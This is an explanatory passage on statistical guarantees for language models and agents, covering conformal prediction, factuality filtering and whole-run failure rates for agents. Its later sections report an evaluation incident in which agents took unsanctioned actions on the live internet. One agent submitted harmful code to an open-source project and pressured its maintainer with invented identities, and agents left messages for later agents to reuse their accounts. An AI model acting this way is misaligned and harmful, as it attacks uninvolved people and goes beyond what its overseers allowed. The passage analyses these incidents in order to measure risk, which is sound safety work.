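$$\Pr\big[\,Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the set for the new input and $Y_{n+1}$ its right answer. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) applies this to the next word in a text. The right answer there is the word that the writer used, so the guarantee is about prediction, not truth.

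When the output is a whole answer, a program cannot score every possible text. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling instead. The language model writes a candidate answer, and the procedure discards it if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to a candidate already in the set. After adding a candidate, the procedure estimates how likely the set is to contain an acceptable answer, and stops once this estimate is high enough. Three thresholds control these decisions.

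The loss comes from an admission function, which marks each candidate as acceptable or not. For X-ray reports, the function extracts the findings from a generated report and compares them with a radiologist's. In one illustration, the first two candidates wrongly mention edema and congestion, and the third is acceptable, so the set is adequate once it includes the third.

Quach and colleagues choose the thresholds with Learn Then Test, a 2021 method by Angelopoulos and colleagues. For each combination of thresholds, the method tests the hypothesis that the failure rate is above $\varepsilon$, correcting for the number of tests. A combination passes if the test rejects this hypothesis. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, any combination that passes gives at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of new prompts a set that contains an acceptable answer.

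The correction can make the test much stricter. Suppose a team tries ten values for each of three thresholds, or 1,000 combinations, on 1,000 calibration prompts, with ε at 10% and δ at 5%. If it uses Hoeffding's inequality and divides δ equally among the combinations, it can accept a combination only if that combination fails on at most 29 of the 1,000 prompts. The team can avoid much of this added strictness by testing the combinations in an order it fixed using other data.

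Quach and colleagues tested the method on question answering, summarization and X-ray reports, and report that it reached many of the desired coverage levels within a limited number of samples. The guarantee applies to a set of candidates, so the user still has to find the acceptable answer in it. If each candidate has a 30% chance of being acceptable, the set needs seven candidates to have a 90% chance of containing an acceptable one, and about five of the seven will be bad. This may be fine for a radiologist who can judge a draft quickly, but it's of little use to a mechanic who asked because they didn't know the answer. And if the model never produces an acceptable answer for 15% of prompts, no thresholds can guarantee 90% coverage, and the method returns an explicit failure instead of a setting.

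Prompt risk control uses similar tests to choose among prompts. With a fixed list of 20 prompts, 1,000 graded examples and 95% confidence, a prompt can be certified to have a failure rate below 10% only if it fails on at most 45 examples. This applies the held-out correction for choosing among $k$ models to prompts. The user still gets a single answer, and the team gives up only the use of those 1,000 examples for improving the prompts.

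### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) takes the opposite approach by shortening the answer. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The procedure deletes claims that score below a cutoff set by split conformal prediction, then merges the rest into a new answer.

Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and only the fourth is false. The answer's calibration score is 0.60, the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. With 99 graded answers and ε at 10%, the procedure sorts their calibration scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cutoff. If that is 0.72, a new answer keeps only the claims that score above 0.72, and with at least 90% probability all of them are true. In the example, this cutoff would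 delete the false claim and two true ones.

The guarantee even permits deleting every claim, because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as a success. A developer who reports 90% factuality should also report how many claims remain after deletion, since a system that often returns an empty answer could meet the same guarantee. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, which builds on Mohri and Hashimoto's method, describes it as keeping a significant proportion of the original output.

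The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. If a team draws 99 graded answers and keeps using the resulting cutoff, there is about a 6% chance that fewer than 85% of its later answers will be free of false claims. Quach and colleagues avoid this with a two-level guarantee, which makes the confidence in the calibration set explicit.

A harder problem is the assumption that an answer is factual if and only if every claim in it is. An answer might contain two claims, "This valve can be reused" and "This applies only to units built before 2010". If the second has a low score, the procedure deletes it, and the remaining claim misleads any mechanic with a newer unit. In a mathematical argument, deleting a doubtful step can leave a conclusion unsupported.

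*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses the second case by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. This is a better loss for reasoning, and it shows how much such a guarantee depends on the definition of success. That definition still relies on a body of knowledge that the evaluators accept as true, and on a language model to divide the text into claims.

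### Coverage on average and for a given kind of prompt

All these guarantees average over prompts. For example, 90% of the questions a maintenance assistant receives might be routine, and the other 10% might be about unusual faults. If 95% of its filtered answers to the routine questions are free of errors, but only 45% of those about unusual faults are, the overall figure is still 90%. A mechanic asking about an unusual fault would be wrong to take that 90% as the chance that the answer is correct.

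Experiments on next-word sets show how large the difference can be. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) compares methods on a translation model, sorting the sets into groups by size and reporting the lowest coverage in any group:

| Method | Overall coverage | Average set size (share of vocabulary) | Coverage in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 92.1% | 48% | 25% |
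| Conformal nucleus sampling | 99.5% | 94% | 33% |

The second method includes nearly the whole vocabulary on average, so its high overall coverage means little. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains that standard nucleus sampling gets most of its coverage from sets of 60,000 to 80,000 tokens. The worst-group figures are less certain than the averages because some of the 75 size groups may contain few examples. Still, a model can have high overall coverage while one group of predictions fails most of the time.

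The simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of prompt. An error rate of 10% requires at least nine graded answers per kind, and 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the cutoff becomes infinite and the procedure deletes everything. Calibrating for fifty kinds of fault at 0.1% would take about 50,000 graded answers. The team must also define the kinds in advance, and a mechanic's question may not fit any of them. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual prompt without further assumptions, because most prompts never appear in the calibration data.

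### The whole run as one trial

For an agent, it is tempting to count each action as a separate example, since a run of 100 steps supplies 100 of them. The failure rate per step says little about the run, however. If each step fails independently and any failure ruins the run, small rates add up quickly:

| Failure rate per step | Failure rate over 100 independent steps | Upper limit without independence |
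|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% |

The upper limit in the last column is the sum of the 100 per-step rates. If failures cluster in the same runs, the true figure can be as low as the rate for a single step. It can be lower still if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes.

A test of single steps can also miss the states an agent reaches after a mistake. If testers start each step from a correct history, they learn how often the agent makes its first mistake. After that mistake, the agent may have deleted a file or be working from a false account of what it has done, and its later steps may be much worse.

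Treating the whole run as one trial avoids these problems. Each run starts from a sampled task, ends at a fixed limit on time or steps, and gets a single loss. By the zero-failure rule, 300 independent runs without a failure show a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. Counting steps instead would require the same amount of testing, because establishing a failure rate of at most 0.01% per step takes 30,000 error-free steps, or 300 runs of 100 steps.

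The runs must be independent of one another. Agents that can write to a shared place may break this condition, because a file, account or message that one agent leaves can change what the next one does.

### Ten runs in 122

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a case that shows how much an interval for agent runs depends on its conditions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge to solve, in a total of 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. The worst run included an attack on open-source software, in which the agent submitted harmful code and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

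Ten in 122 is 8.2%, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. AISI's account gives the counts for two of the models separately, from which the other figures in this table follow:

| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 4.0–14.6% |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10–36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1–15% |
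| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0–8% |

The pooled interval describes a mixture of seven models, and nobody would deploy that mixture. The pooled rate would have been 3.4% if AISI had run all seven equally often and each had kept its observed rate. The second row is the relevant one for a decision about Mythos 5.

Even that row covers only runs under the same conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The public versions of these models run under different conditions, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

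The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions were part of one sustained line of activity. The correct interval is therefore probably wider than the one in the table, but there is no simple way to calculate how much wider. AISI also published this evaluation because something had gone wrong in it, so the rate is likely to be higher than in a typical evaluation.

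*AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity runs and found three in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. That is about 2 in 100,000, nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's rate. But the environments were supposed to be sealed, and the models reached the internet only because of a misconfiguration. An agent in a properly sealed environment cannot attack a real company, so those runs provide almost no evidence of what it would do with access. A useful rate would divide the number of incidents by the number of runs in which an attack was possible.

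The count also depends on who looks for incidents and how they look. Anthropic later put the number of its incidents at four, all in evaluations built by the same partner. In a larger scan, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring to the extent that Claude recognizes such incidents. Without an estimate of how many it misses, the second term in the grader formula is unknown.

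In October 2026, the two organizations published further analyses. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to runs that have reached that point, so it is consistent with the 21% of Mythos 5 runs in AISI's test. If 5% of runs reached that point, attacks by this route would occur in about 4% of all runs. Replays are a good way to compare models in a dangerous situation, but estimating a failure rate for whole runs also requires knowing how often the situation arises.

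### Scores in system cards

Developers release most new frontier models with a system card that describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. These cards typically give scores on sets of prompts or tasks, sometimes with error bars. No recent card seems to state a generalization bound of the kind specified in LM-04.

If a model card reports 10 unsafe answers to 1,000 independent prompts, anyone can calculate a held-out test bound: the rate of unsafe answers is at most 1.7%, at 95% confidence. But readers usually lack the other information the bound requires: what population the prompts represent, how often the grader passes an unsafe answer, and whether the developer used the same prompts to choose between versions of the model. Deliberately difficult prompts, for example, can be excellent for finding weaknesses but may not represent any population of users, in which case an error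 bar on the score does not predict the failure rate in service.

### Fixed tasks and open-ended ones

Statistical guarantees are well justified for an assistant with a narrow task, such as finding pages in one aircraft's maintenance manual. The operator can sample the questions the assistant receives, an expert can check whether each page it returns is the right one, and the resulting bound has the same meaning as a bound for a runway detector.

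One objection to extending this to general-purpose systems is that they have no fixed task, so any failure rate depends on an arbitrary mixture of tasks. A developer could answer this by sampling from last month's actual use, at least for as long as use stays the same. The loss would remain a problem, because the sample would contain legal advice, poems, computer code and business plans, and no single grader can reliably recognize failure in all of them. Some failures, such as a bad business plan, become visible only years later.

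Software limits can replace some statistical guarantees. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. If an agent has no route to the internet, its operator does not need a bound on how often it would attack strangers there. An agent with open access is much harder to certify. AISI noticed the July incident only because its general security monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network. A grader would have had to find every account the agent created and every person it contacted before marking a run as harmless.
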